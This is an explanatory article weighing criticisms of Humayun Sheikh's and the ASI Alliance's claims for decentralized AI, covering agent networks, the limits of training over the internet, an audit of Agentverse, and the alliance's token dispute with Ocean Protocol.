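# Criticisms of Humayun Sheikh's claims for decentralized AI and crypto-AI

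## What Sheikh and the ASI Alliance claim

Humayun Sheikh is the chief executive of Fetch.ai, which builds software agents and a blockchain for them. He also chairs the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance), a group of blockchain projects that share one crypto token. The alliance wants advanced AI to be developed on open networks that no single company owns. In this approach, called decentralized AI, many independent parties supply the computing and data, or share control. Critics doubt that such a network can produce the most capable models. They suspect that the word "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) mainly serves to promote the token, and they worry that nobody could supervise AI built this way. Few critics mention Sheikh by name, and most write about the alliance or decentralized AI in general. Sheikh's own claims are much narrower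 than the alliance's name suggests.

### Sheikh and Fetch.ai

Sheikh came to Britain from Pakistan as a student, trained as a computer scientist and went into the games industry. Around that time he met Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In a 2024 interview with the podcast Thinking Crypto, Sheikh said that he was DeepMind's first investor, that he looked after its commercial side, and that he left after Google bought the company. CoinDesk's *Humayun Sheikh*, a speaker biography for a 2025 conference, describes him as "a founding investor in DeepMind". Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the investment is best treated as his own claim.

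Sheikh founded Fetch.ai with Toby Simpson and Thomas Hain. Zonebourse, a financial data site, lists the company as based in Cambridge. Sheikh says the idea came out of DeepMind, where training models had proved very expensive and the benefit went to large corporations that already had the data and the computers. He wanted to break AI into smaller pieces that ordinary people and small firms could use. Those pieces became agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and deal with other software or people on a user's behalf.

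### Blockchain, tokens and FET

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers. Each keeps a copy, and all follow the same rules for accepting new entries, so no single owner can secretly change old ones. Some blockchains also run programs and record the results. Ethereum is the best known of these, and Sheikh says it got him seriously interested in blockchains.

A token is a tradable unit on such a record. Fetch.ai's token is called FET, and users pay fees in it when they write to the blockchain. The operators who check new entries lock up FET as a deposit, which is called staking. They earn rewards for this and can lose the deposit if they cheat. Agents can pay each other in FET. Holders also use it to vote, and when Sheikh gave his 2024 interview they were voting on whether to merge FET with two other tokens. People also buy and sell FET on exchanges, often with no interest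 in agents.

### The alliance and its products

In March 2024, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol announced the merger that created the alliance, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*. SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded, brought research on new kinds of AI. Ocean brought tools for sharing and selling data without giving up control of it, and Fetch.ai brought the agents and the blockchain. Sheikh's reason for joining them was that a developer building an AI application needs all of these components, and until then had to get each one from a different project and pay for it in a different token.

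In the swap, holders of Ocean's or SingularityNET's token received about 0.433 of the shared token for each one they had, while FET holders kept the number they had. Sheikh denied that issuing all these new tokens diluted anyone. If FET had a total market value of three billion, he said, and the other projects brought the total to six or seven billion, a FET holder would own a smaller share of a larger pot, worth the same as before. That arithmetic is right for the day of the swap, provided that the market values the incoming projects at the conversion rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the holding will keep its value afterwards. Sheikh also expected FET to take the name ASI within weeks, but the token was still trading as FET when the exchange Bybit opened a new futures contract on it on 4 December 2026, as EconoTimes' *Bybit Lists FETUSDT Perpetual With Leverage Available Up to 75x* (2026)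 shows.

CUDOS, a supplier of computing power, joined later in 2024. Ocean left in October 2025 amid a dispute with Sheikh. The current members are Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, and their main products are at very different stages of development.

Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for hosting, listing and finding agents, is open for use, as is ASI:One, an assistant that passes a user's requests to those agents. In late November 2026, Fetch.ai's home page, *Search and Discover*, advertised ASI:One as a personal AI that books flights, reserves dinner and manages a calendar, with "millions of agents ready to act". That number is hard to reconcile with an independent audit of Agentverse reported by Forkast. The ASI Alliance also has its own family of language models, ASI-1. In January 2026, it described one of them, ASI-1 Mini, as compact, fast and built for agents, but did not present it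 there as a match for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

ASI:Cloud rents out graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and gives paying customers access to open-source language models. CUDOS supplies the hardware and SingularityNET the software. In *ASI:Cloud exits beta and starts delivering enterprise-grade AI workloads*, the ASI Alliance announced that the service had left its trial phase.

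The unfinished part is ASI:Chain, a planned blockchain designed for agents from the start. New blockchains usually go through a developers' network, then a public test network, and finally a main network where the assets are real. The developers' network opened in November 2025. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the target for the main network. The latest news, reported in CoinMarketCap's *Latest Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) News Update* (2026), is a wallet upgrade in November with a page for moving assets between test networks. In 2024, Sheikh hoped the alliance would have "the chain for AI" within twelve months, but more than two years later the chain it designed for that purpose is still in testing.

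### Sheikh's argument

Sheikh's argument starts with the limits of search engines. Someone travelling from London to Paris tomorrow needs a train seat, a hotel room and a cab, and perhaps a reminder to take an umbrella, but a search returns thirty thousand web pages. Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that Google never did this job properly, so companies such as Booking.com emerged to gather offers in one place. Language models solve half of the problem because they can interpret the traveller's request, but when he spoke they could not order the cab. In his scheme, each hotel, railway and taxi firm connects an agent to its existing booking system. The traveller's agent finds these agents, requests what the traveller needs and pays, and the blockchain records who did what.

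But somebody has to run the directory. "So where's this Google of these agents?" Sheikh asked in a podcast interview on which Solana Compass based *Does the Internet Really Need Blockchain-Powered AI?*. A company that owned the directory could choose which hotel an agent finds first and charge both sides for the introduction. Booking sites are in roughly that position now. Sheikh wants the directory to run on the blockchain instead. An agent's past transactions could then also serve as its reputation, which it could carry between services.

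This is the best part of his case because it requires little of a blockchain beyond what blockchains already do, which is keep a list, move payments and preserve a history. A skeptic will reply that an ordinary database can do all three faster and for less money. Sheikh more or less agrees that a big company could keep such a record, but he objects to who would then control it.

Sheikh's view of who should own advanced AI also rests on control. He says large companies make unintended mistakes, and gives the example of Google's trouble with its image software. In his account, if a company's self-teaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) built up a wrong model of the world, nobody outside the company could see it happening. On an open network, he says, a regulator could check whose data went into training and which agent took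 which action. He acknowledges in the same interview that decentralized systems are harder to govern.

The alliance also claims that decentralization improves resilience. *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (ASI Alliance, 2025) says ASI:Chain addresses problems including "security vulnerability due to excessive centralization". If one provider holds the computers and the data, one outage, break-in or policy change affects everyone who depends on it. Spreading them over many parties removes that single point of failure, as long as the parties are independent of one another. The September 2026 theft of 8.7 million FET and the linked attacks on two partner projects, reported in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026), put that independence in some doubt.

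Sheikh also argues that decentralization would help small developers. He says that students want to build models and earn money from them but that centralized platforms give them no way to do it, although he cites Hugging Face, whose site lets anyone publish models, as a good centralized example. In his view, an open network would let them list a model or an agent alongside everyone else's and collect payment directly, and users who found one model biased could switch to another supplier's. He also relies heavily on the enthusiasm of crypto developers, who in his experience will work through the night on a project they believe in. It is unclear how much that enthusiasm would help them compete with a rival that has a thousand times the budget.

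Sheikh is more candid about the weak points than the alliance's marketing is. He told Thinking Crypto that decentralization is "a lot tougher to do" and that people won't adopt the technology unless it becomes at least as efficient as the centralized kind. He thinks some people will prefer open networks and others the big companies, and does not predict that the networks will replace the companies. He said of crypto as a whole that "we have this wonderful solution, but we don't have a problem", because people had struggled to find uses for it outside finance and games. AI was supposed to provide one. In the interview that Solana Compass summarizes, he also grants that earlier attempts to let people sell their data had largely failed. He thinks people want better service rather than a way to sell data. So Fetch.ai was working with the engineering company Bosch on predicting when machines need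 maintenance, and a machine's owner would get some of the value of the data it produces.

### Three claims under one name

Almost all of this concerns a network on which agents can find and pay each other. That claim is Sheikh's own, and he says he held it years before ChatGPT made language models popular. The network needs good models, but Fetch.ai doesn't have to build them.

A much bolder claim is that a decentralized network can train large models itself, using computers with different owners in many places, connected over the internet. In 2024 Sheikh came close to denying this. He said that building large language models was "a big boys game" that required the money of a company like Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, and that a smallish company like his needed "to sit above it". He expected three or four firms to train the foundation models, the large general models that others build on,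 and to sell them as a commodity along with their cloud services. He said the alliance's computing power was for training specialist models for particular jobs, though he did think better techniques would reduce the need for computing and data over time. But the alliance advertises decentralized computing, its own language model and superintelligence together, so critics can reasonably take it to be promising more than specialist models. It rents out chips through ASI:Cloud, but that isn't evidence that chips scattered across the internet can train a large model together.

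The claim to have a route to AGI comes mainly from Goertzel, the chief executive of SingularityNET. A November 2025 statement from the ASI Alliance says he is also the alliance's chief executive. His route is Hyperon, a software framework that combines neural networks with formal logic and with programs that improve by a kind of evolution. It stores knowledge as a graph of linked facts and has its own programming language, MeTTa, which lets an AI system reason about its own code and change it. The version released that month was an early one, and Goertzel said more work remained. The alliance described it as fast on "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks" and said its performance on denser workloads would improve. Goertzel's theory of safety, which he described in an interview with DL News, is that developers check what code will do before it runs and token holders' votes guard against malicious changes.

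Sheikh has said that the alliance needs to build general intelligence and then move on to superintelligence, but he leaves the research to Goertzel's team and describes superintelligence as "down the line". As chairman, he is still responsible for the alliance's use of "superintelligence" in its name.

Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others. If networks of scattered computers never catch up with the big data centers, agents could still trade on Fetch.ai's network using models that others trained, and Hyperon would be only partly affected because it does not rely on neural networks alone. A busy market for agents would provide almost no evidence about whether Goertzel is on the way to AGI.

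The criticisms fall into three disputes. The first, about capability, is whether a token-funded network can build frontier AI, and it mostly concerns decentralized AI in general. The second, about money and governance, covers the alliance's name, its token and who decides how to spend the funds, and it involves Sheikh personally in the quarrel with Ocean. The third, about oversight, is whether anyone can monitor, correct or stop AI that no single company controls.

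## Whether a token network can build frontier AI

The broadest technical criticism of crypto-AI is Rischan Mafrur's *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (2025), a review of ten AI tokens by a finance researcher at Macquarie University. The ten include the tokens of all three founding members of the ASI Alliance. Mafrur found that in nearly every project, the AI runs off-chain, on ordinary computers, while the blockchain handles payments, identities and access. Projects do this because the computers that check a blockchain all repeat the same work, so a large model running on-chain would have to run once on each of them.

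When the computing happens off-chain, users have to trust whoever did it. If someone pays for an answer from a large model and the operator secretly uses a cheaper one, the blockchain records only the payment. Some projects withhold payment until delivery or keep reputation scores, but Mafrur thinks these measures add friction and can't guarantee a correct result. He is criticizing AI tokens as a class, but he applies the point specifically to Fetch.ai, whose agents run off-chain and use the blockchain mainly to settle payments and verify identity.

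### One request, step by step

For a traveller to book a hotel room in Paris through Fetch.ai, the hotel's agent must first register in the Almanac, the company's directory of agents. According to Fetch.ai's guide *Registering in Almanac Contract*, the agent pays a fee and signs a number with its private key, which proves that whoever made the entry controls the agent's address. The blockchain secures this step well, but it can't prove that the address belongs to the hotel. To establish that, Fetch.ai asks companies to add a snippet of code to their existing websites. Sheikh described this to VentureBeat as "reusing the trust layer the web already spent decades building".

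The traveller then types a request into ASI:One. A language model on ordinary servers interprets it, looks for suitable agents and picks one. The Almanac's entries are on the blockchain, but the search service belongs to Agentverse, and the blockchain doesn't show why one hotel ranked above another. Fetch.ai therefore has the power over rankings that Sheikh didn't want any company to have.

ASI:One sends its message over the internet to the server that the hotel's agent listed when it registered. In the sample entry in Fetch.ai's *Almanac API* documentation, that server is one of Agentverse's own. The hotel's agent then looks for a free room and quotes a price, also off-chain, and nobody outside can tell whether it checked the booking system or made the answer up. The blockchain records the payment if the traveller pays in FET but not if they pay by card, which Agentverse also supports, and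 in both cases the hotel determines whether a room is available.

This is a minor problem for hotel bookings, since people already trust hotels they find online. The objection is much stronger when the product is computation itself, such as time on a stranger's chips or an answer from a particular model. Mafrur discusses some possible remedies. An operator could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, but so far this works only for small models. Secure chips could certify the computation, but users would then have to trust the chip's maker. Several operators could run the same job and compare answers, but this multiplies the cost.

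Mafrur's assessment of Fetch.ai is more favorable than his paper's title suggests. He calls it "a strong example" of how a blockchain can coordinate AI systems in real settings, and mentions growing adoption, active developers and a custom blockchain that reduces delays. But his main source for the design is Fetch.ai's own 2018 white paper, so his praise is better evidence that the plan is sensible than that the network is heavily used.

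### Why training over the internet is hard

Mafrur also argues that decentralized networks can't supply the computing power needed to train large language models. This criticism applies to decentralized AI in general and has little to do with blockchains.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) should change and updates them. When many chips share the work, each processes part of the batch, and they must combine the changes they calculated before starting the next step. In a data center, they do this over extremely fast cables.

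Home internet connections are far too slow to train a frontier model in the ordinary way. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI calculated that if people with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second trained a model with 671 billion parameters this way, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years. Long delays and unreliable machines would slow it further, because everyone waits for the slowest participant and some participants switch off partway through. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can deal with unreliable machines, and considers bandwidth the more serious problem.

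Researchers have found several ways around it. With DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before the machines combine their results, which cuts traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Machines can also send each correction with fewer digits, or send only the largest corrections and save the rest for later. Pluralis Research instead splits the model across machines, so no participant needs enough memory to hold all of it.

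These methods make training less efficient. Using eight machines instead of one under DiLoCo is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a data center to get the same result. Even so, it concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible. Whether anyone could gather enough computers is much more doubtful.

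### How long the gap would take to close

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year:

ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) = 6.91 / 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

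Decentralized training runs would then catch up with frontier runs at the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold. The timing depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralized runs grew tenfold a year, which would still be remarkable, catching up would take ten years.

Epoch AI looked for precedents to judge how long the fast growth in decentralized training could last. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model of roughly GPT-4's size in 100 days. Bitcoin is a better precedent for Sheikh because its participants work for tokens. Its network contains about $30 billion of equipment, enough money to buy an AI data center big enough for a frontier training run in 2025. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, but they show that a token can pay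 for hardware on that scale. Epoch AI estimates from these cases that the fast growth could last another three to six years, and it doesn't expect decentralized training to catch up with the frontier this decade.

### The Bittensor model

The best counterexample to the skeptics comes from Bittensor, a rival blockchain network that pays participants in its own token for AI work. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe using the network to train a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (here, the word fragments that models read). They called the run the largest of its kind as of March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed in total, about 17 at a time.

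The engineering is impressive. Participants exchanged corrections only once every 30 steps. Each machine sent the 64 largest corrections from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 at the usual 32 bits would take about 146 times as much data. In each cycle, the machines worked for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

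Lidin and colleagues also had to deal with strangers who might cheat for the reward. Their checking software applies a participant's corrections and measures whether the model's errors shrink on a small sample of text. It then compares the effect on the text assigned to that participant with the effect on other text. Corrections that help more on the other text receive a negative score, because the participant may have copied them from someone else. This partially answers Mafrur, since the network can check work with little computation and without redoing it. But the method depends on training having a simple measure of success, and most of the tasks agents do for people have no such measure. The AI work also still ran off-chain, and the corrections passed through storage from a single company, Cloudflare.

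The finished model performs respectably. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored lower, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fully controlled. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so a model that roughly matches it is far behind the frontier of 2026.

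A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI put the largest earlier runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and if frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in late 2026 would use several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

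Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet whose technical report came out fifteen months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier, and at that pace the gap would hardly close. Two runs are a poor basis for a trend, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the 20-fold figure.

Covenant-72B is good evidence that a token can bring together strangers with expensive equipment to train a competent large model. It is weaker evidence that such a network opens AI to everyone, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data center hardware. The students whom Sheikh wants to help could not have joined with a laptop.

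The network's independence is also in dispute. In April 2026, a month after the paper, the model's developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control for himself, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused him of cutting off token rewards, but Steeves denied that he could do this to a project, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

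Covenant-72B shows that the ASI Alliance's advertised ambition isn't absurd, but the alliance didn't build the model and has a different network, software and token. To show that the alliance can also train such a model, its own members would have to complete a comparable run and publish the details.

### What works on Agentverse

The evidence is more direct for Sheikh's main project, the agent network. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse in early 2026. They counted 204 documented endpoints, addresses where a program can ask the service to do a specific task, such as starting an agent or fetching its logs. With a standard access key, 29 worked fully and another 15 needed further authentication or extra parameters.

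Many addresses in the documentation led nowhere, which Dey and Viradecha took as a sign that Fetch.ai had described more than it had built. But the other 160 endpoints should not be called broken, because the two tested endpoints by category, one old version of the interface had been retired entirely, and Fetch.ai was still changing the service.

They also list 62 missing capabilities. That number overstates the problem, because they measured Agentverse against their own design for what an agent platform should offer by 2030, which borrows heavily from Amazon's cloud services. The list includes insurance for agents, for example, which few people will fault Fetch.ai for lacking. Other gaps are more basic. Each agent could run only as a single copy, developers had no separate place to test their code, and all the agents in an account shared the same stored passwords and keys.

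Two of the gaps directly affect Sheikh's argument that regulators could trace agents' actions. Dey and Viradecha found no permanent record of what agents do, only logs that cover a limited period, and no cryptographic proof linking an action to the agent that took it. Agents do have cryptographic identities, so Fetch.ai could build such a record, but it hadn't at the time of the audit.

Dey and Viradecha admire the platform, which makes their unflattering numbers easier to believe. They call it the "strongest decentralised foundation currently available" for what they have in mind, praise its open registration and built-in payments, and offer their list of gaps as a roadmap. In a small speed test, all eight operations they timed usually responded within about a third of a second.

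### Thirty-six thousand agents or two million

Dey and Viradecha take their number of agents from Kantor's *State of AI Agents* (2026). Kantor counted 36,338 agents on Agentverse in March 2026, the largest total among the 15 registries he covered. Four months earlier, Fetch.ai had told VentureBeat that Agentverse hosted more than two million, about 55 times as many.

The two figures may measure different things. Registrations in the Almanac expire unless the agent renews them, and Fetch.ai's documentation page *The Almanac* explains that an expired agent's information becomes inaccessible. A count of every agent ever registered could therefore be far larger than a count of those listed today. Fetch.ai may also count agents that Kantor's method misses, and he doesn't explain exactly how he counted. Agentverse's search can't resolve the difference because it shows at most 10,000 results, and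 searches for broad words such as "news" and "data" reach that limit.

If expired registrations explain most of the difference, the home page's claim of millions "ready to act" is misleading. Even the smaller number counts listings, so it doesn't show how many agents do anything useful. Sheikh told VentureBeat that 90% of AI agents never get used. He blamed the lack of a good directory, which is the problem Agentverse is supposed to solve.

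### The ASI-1 models

Public descriptions of ASI-1 give little detail about how the ASI Alliance built it. Sheikh told VentureBeat that the system is "a mix of agentic and expert models" and that his company built ASI-1 and tuned it for agents. Fetch.ai's exhibitor entry for the Great British Business Show, *ASI:One*, describes an assistant that breaks a request into parts and sends each one to "the best-fit model or domain agent". Outside observers Dey and Viradecha describe a main model that adapts to the request and a lighter version for simpler uses.

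All of this fits either a model that the alliance trained from scratch or one that it adapted from somebody else's. The descriptions don't include the number of parameters or the amount of training text, so the calculation for Covenant-72B can't be repeated here. They also don't include an independent test of the model's ability. Dey and Viradecha measured how quickly Agentverse responded, not how well ASI-1 reasons. The product shows that Fetch.ai can offer an assistant connected to agents, but it isn't evidence that a decentralized network can train a competitive model.

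### Which claims the replies rescue

Sheikh responds to the compute gap by arguing that an agent network doesn't need to train frontier models, because it can use other companies' models and add specialists. "One large model isn't enough", he told VentureBeat. This fully defends his claim about agents against the objection based on Epoch AI's numbers. It doesn't address the audit or Mafrur's point about unverifiable work, which are the criticisms that concern agents.

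Sheikh's argument about ownership is also weaker if three or four companies supply the models that interpret everyone's requests, because those companies can raise their prices, change how the models behave or cut off a customer. An open directory would let users switch suppliers, but only among those few.

Goertzel replies that AGI will come from a different architecture, his Hyperon framework. If Hyperon needs far less computing than today's language models, a thousandfold gap in computing matters much less. That would answer this objection to the claim about AGI, but it gives no reason to believe the claim. A good reason would be a Hyperon system that matched leading models on difficult general tasks with a small fraction of their computing.

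Neither reply shows that a decentralized network can train frontier models. Sheikh more or less gives up that claim, and Goertzel addresses a different question. The evidence does support a more modest goal, though it falls short of the "superintelligence" in the alliance's name. Covenant-72B suggests that a token network can train models big enough for many of the specialist jobs Sheikh has in mind. Epoch AI also expects decentralized projects to keep producing useful open models some distance behind the frontier.

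## The superintelligence name, the token's price and the break with Ocean Protocol

If a token network might produce useful specialist models but not superintelligence, the cynical explanation for the alliance's name is that the word "superintelligence" helps to sell FET. Few published critics attack the name itself. Most of the evidence for the cynical explanation concerns AI tokens in general, and what relates to Sheikh and his partners comes mainly from their quarrel with Ocean.

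### Hype and motive

Mafrur's review of AI tokens cites an event study that compared the tokens' prices after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 with what they would probably have been otherwise. It found that AI tokens gained up to 41% within two weeks, although ChatGPT didn't run on any of their networks. In 2024, researchers at Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, also said the value of AI tokens was overstated.

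So buyers will pay more for an AI token because of someone else's product, which gives every project with such a token a financial reason to make the grandest claims about AI that it can. Those projects include Fetch.ai and its partners, which announced their alliance on 27 March 2024. FET reached its record price of $3.47 the next day, as Tsentsura notes in *What Caused the Fetch.ai-Ocean Protocol Dispute?* (2025).

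But we can't tell what the founders believed from the token's price. FET could have risen just as much if they were sincere about superintelligence, and some buyers may have cared about the merger and ignored the name. Fetch.ai had also published its plan for a network of agents in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so Sheikh can't have invented his AI story to profit from that boom. What the founders did with their own tokens would be better evidence of motive, and they and Ocean now accuse each other over their handling of tokens.

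The best defense of the name is that it describes a goal. *Three-Body Problem* (2024), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the alliance's founding paper defines superintelligence as AI "smarter than the smartest human". That standard is looser than the usual one, but the alliance has released nothing that meets it. Giving FET a matching name was mainly a rebranding and involved no new contract, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

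### What the merger joined

The founders gave more ambitious reasons for merging than the inconvenience of paying in three tokens. Their announcement, in ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, promised decentralized AI infrastructure "at scale" and faster investment in AGI.

The exact conversion rates were 0.433226 FET for each OCEAN, Ocean's token, and 0.433350 FET for each AGIX, SingularityNET's token. The founders calculated them from a market snapshot two days before the announcement. The ASI Alliance's *What does this mean for my $OCEAN tokens?* gives the total supply after the merger as 2.63055 billion.

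The partners merged little else. Each kept its company, staff and treasury, and none had a fixed obligation to work with the others. Mayer Brown compared the arrangement to a joint venture. The plan added a new foundation in Singapore, with a council of Sheikh, Goertzel and Ocean's co-founders, Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy.

An obvious weakness of this design was that any of the three partners that sold FET from its own treasury would keep all the proceeds, while everyone who held FET would share the loss if the price fell.

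Token holders had few ways to prevent it. The plan required their vote to admit new projects, issue more tokens or change the council's constitution. Two thirds of the council also had to agree, and then each of the three foundations had to ratify the decision. The council could choose to put other questions to a vote. Mayer Brown pointed out that neither the council nor the foundations owed token holders a fiduciary duty, the legal duty that forbids a company's directors from putting their own interests first.

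Mayer Brown gave a similar warning about decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose funds and rules are supposed to follow token holders' votes. It wrote that, in practice, a handful of people with the keys to the wallet often control the DAO. The partners also joined the alliance in very different ways. Fetch.ai's token holders voted three times and SingularityNET's needed a supermajority, but Ocean joined without a token-holder vote.

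### The quarrel over Ocean's treasury

The disputed tokens date from May 2023, when Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, "for community incentives". It put them in a multisig, a wallet that requires several keyholders to approve each payment. The ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* points out that the alliance's founding paper of April 2024 still earmarked about 700 million OCEAN for community incentives.

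In June 2025, OceanDAO, which Ocean describes as separate from its foundation, set up a Cayman Islands company called Ocean Expeditions and moved its assets there. Pon was the sole director. On 1 July, the treasury's keyholders converted almost all of the community tokens into FET:

661,218,319 OCEAN × 0.433226 ≈ 286.46 million FET

286.46 million / 2,630.55 million ≈ 10.9% of the total supply

The conversion almost certainly happened in July 2025. The plaintiffs who later sued Ocean give that date, and so does Ocean's own account, according to the alliance, though the two sides agree on little else. Tsentsura dates it to July 2024.

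Bubblemaps, a firm that analyzes blockchain transactions, found that about 90 million FET went straight to GSR Markets, a trading firm that arranges large private deals, and that the keyholders spread the other 196 million over 30 new wallets at the end of August. By 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm, according to Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping 120 million in Fetch AI tokens*. Such transfers usually come before a sale, but Bubblemaps said it couldn't confirm that Ocean had sold the tokens, and trades inside an exchange don't appear on the blockchain.

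Ocean resigned from the alliance on 9 October 2025, with immediate effect. It said it wanted independent funding and control of its own token, and planned to use part of its spin-offs' profits to buy and destroy OCEAN. Ocean also gave a harsher account, which Hayes summarizes in *Beyond the Token Merger*. Ocean said Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all the treasury's OCEAN into FET, and that it had refused because the treasury belonged to an independent third party. It also accused the alliance of "prioritizing show over practical product development".

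That last accusation is similar to the charge about the name, and it comes from a founding member, though one with an obvious interest in blaming its former partners. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's account, and it is unclear how a refusal to convert fits with the conversion in July. But if Fetch.ai did ask for the conversion, it can hardly object to it, and the case against Ocean depends on what the keyholders did with the FET afterwards.

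Sheikh began publicly asking questions the day after Ocean left. In a 15 October post included in the Bubblemaps (2025) file on the case, he wrote that if Ocean had done this as a stand-alone project, "it would be classed as a rug pull", crypto slang for founders taking investors' money and disappearing. He added that this was only his opinion. He later accused Ocean of converting community reward tokens "for their own pockets". He also offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify OceanDAO's keyholders and their links to Ocean's foundation.

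Ocean called the allegations unfounded. According to BeInCrypto's *Ocean Protocol denies token theft allegations*, its main defense is that Ocean Expeditions is an independent body that holds the treasury for the community and has no obligations to the alliance. Ocean says the alliance had no claim to the tokens because neither Ocean Expeditions nor OceanDAO signed the merger agreement.

This may turn out to be legally sound, but it doesn't show that the community was in charge. Pon co-founded Ocean, had a seat in the alliance's leadership and was the sole director of the company that held the community's tokens. The ASI Alliance, though an opponent, reasonably asked in its open note who had chosen the keyholders and whether any vote had authorized the conversion or the sales.

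The proceeds are also in dispute. According to Ocean, as cited in the alliance's note, Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million for the community. The plaintiffs allege sales of about 263 million FET, which would mean an average price of 8.5 cents. FET was worth roughly three to eight times that between July and October 2025. Either Ocean Expeditions sold far fewer tokens than the plaintiffs allege, or it accepted very poor prices, or the $22.4 million doesn't include all the proceeds.

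Ocean also accused Fetch.ai and SingularityNET of selling more than $500 million of FET themselves. If true, this would be more relevant to criticism of the superintelligence name than anything Ocean did, because those two projects still use the name. But Ocean is in a legal fight with them, and crypto projects commonly sell tokens to pay their staff, so even a large total wouldn't prove that the founders were profiting from hype.

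The ASI Alliance also acted unilaterally. Its board announced in *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* that it would suspend the bridge, which converts OCEAN into FET. Ocean says that Fetch.ai still owed the bridge 110.9 million FET. At the merger rate, that would cover about 256 million OCEAN, close to the 270 million that holders had not yet converted. The disputed FET was therefore, in effect, the reserve for ordinary OCEAN holders who wanted to convert.

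The board asked lawyers whether the alliance's community could decide what to do with those tokens, including destroying them. Many of the OCEAN holders who stood to lose might have had no vote, and they had played no part in moving the treasury's tokens.

### The lawsuit

In late October 2025, a settlement looked likely. GeoStaking, which runs one of the computers that check Fetch.ai's blockchain, was mediating. Sheikh offered to drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the tokens, and on 24 October the news site Cointelegraph posted that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET.

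Eleven days later, on 4 November, a Fetch.ai company and three token holders filed *Fetch Compute v. Pon* in federal court in New York. The defendants are Pon, McConaghy, a third co-founder named Christina Pon, Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions and OceanDAO. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* lists claims including fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. The plaintiffs are suing on behalf of a wider class of token holders for damages and the return of any improper gains.

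The plaintiffs argue that Ocean described OceanDAO as "fully decentralized and autonomous" and promised that smart contracts, programs on the blockchain, would pay out the community tokens as rewards. They say FET and AGIX holders relied on those promises when they approved the merger. They also say a small group could move the tokens without anyone's approval. The court would have to decide whether blog posts and a "vision" paper can create a binding promise. Preston Byrne, a lawyer for Ocean's foundation, told CryptoSlate that the suit "seems designed for consumption on social media".

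In February 2026, the founders and an associated organization asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that it has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over a decentralized organization, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. Law360 listed no ruling on that argument as of May 2026. If the defendants win on jurisdiction, the New York case could end without any finding about who owned the tokens or who sold them.

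### How much of FET's fall was Ocean's doing

FET had lost most of its value before the treasury converted a single token.

| Date | Approximate price of FET | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | $3.47 | |
| 1 July 2025 | $0.67 | 81% |
| Late October 2025 | $0.26 | 93% |
| September 2026 | $0.14 | 96% |

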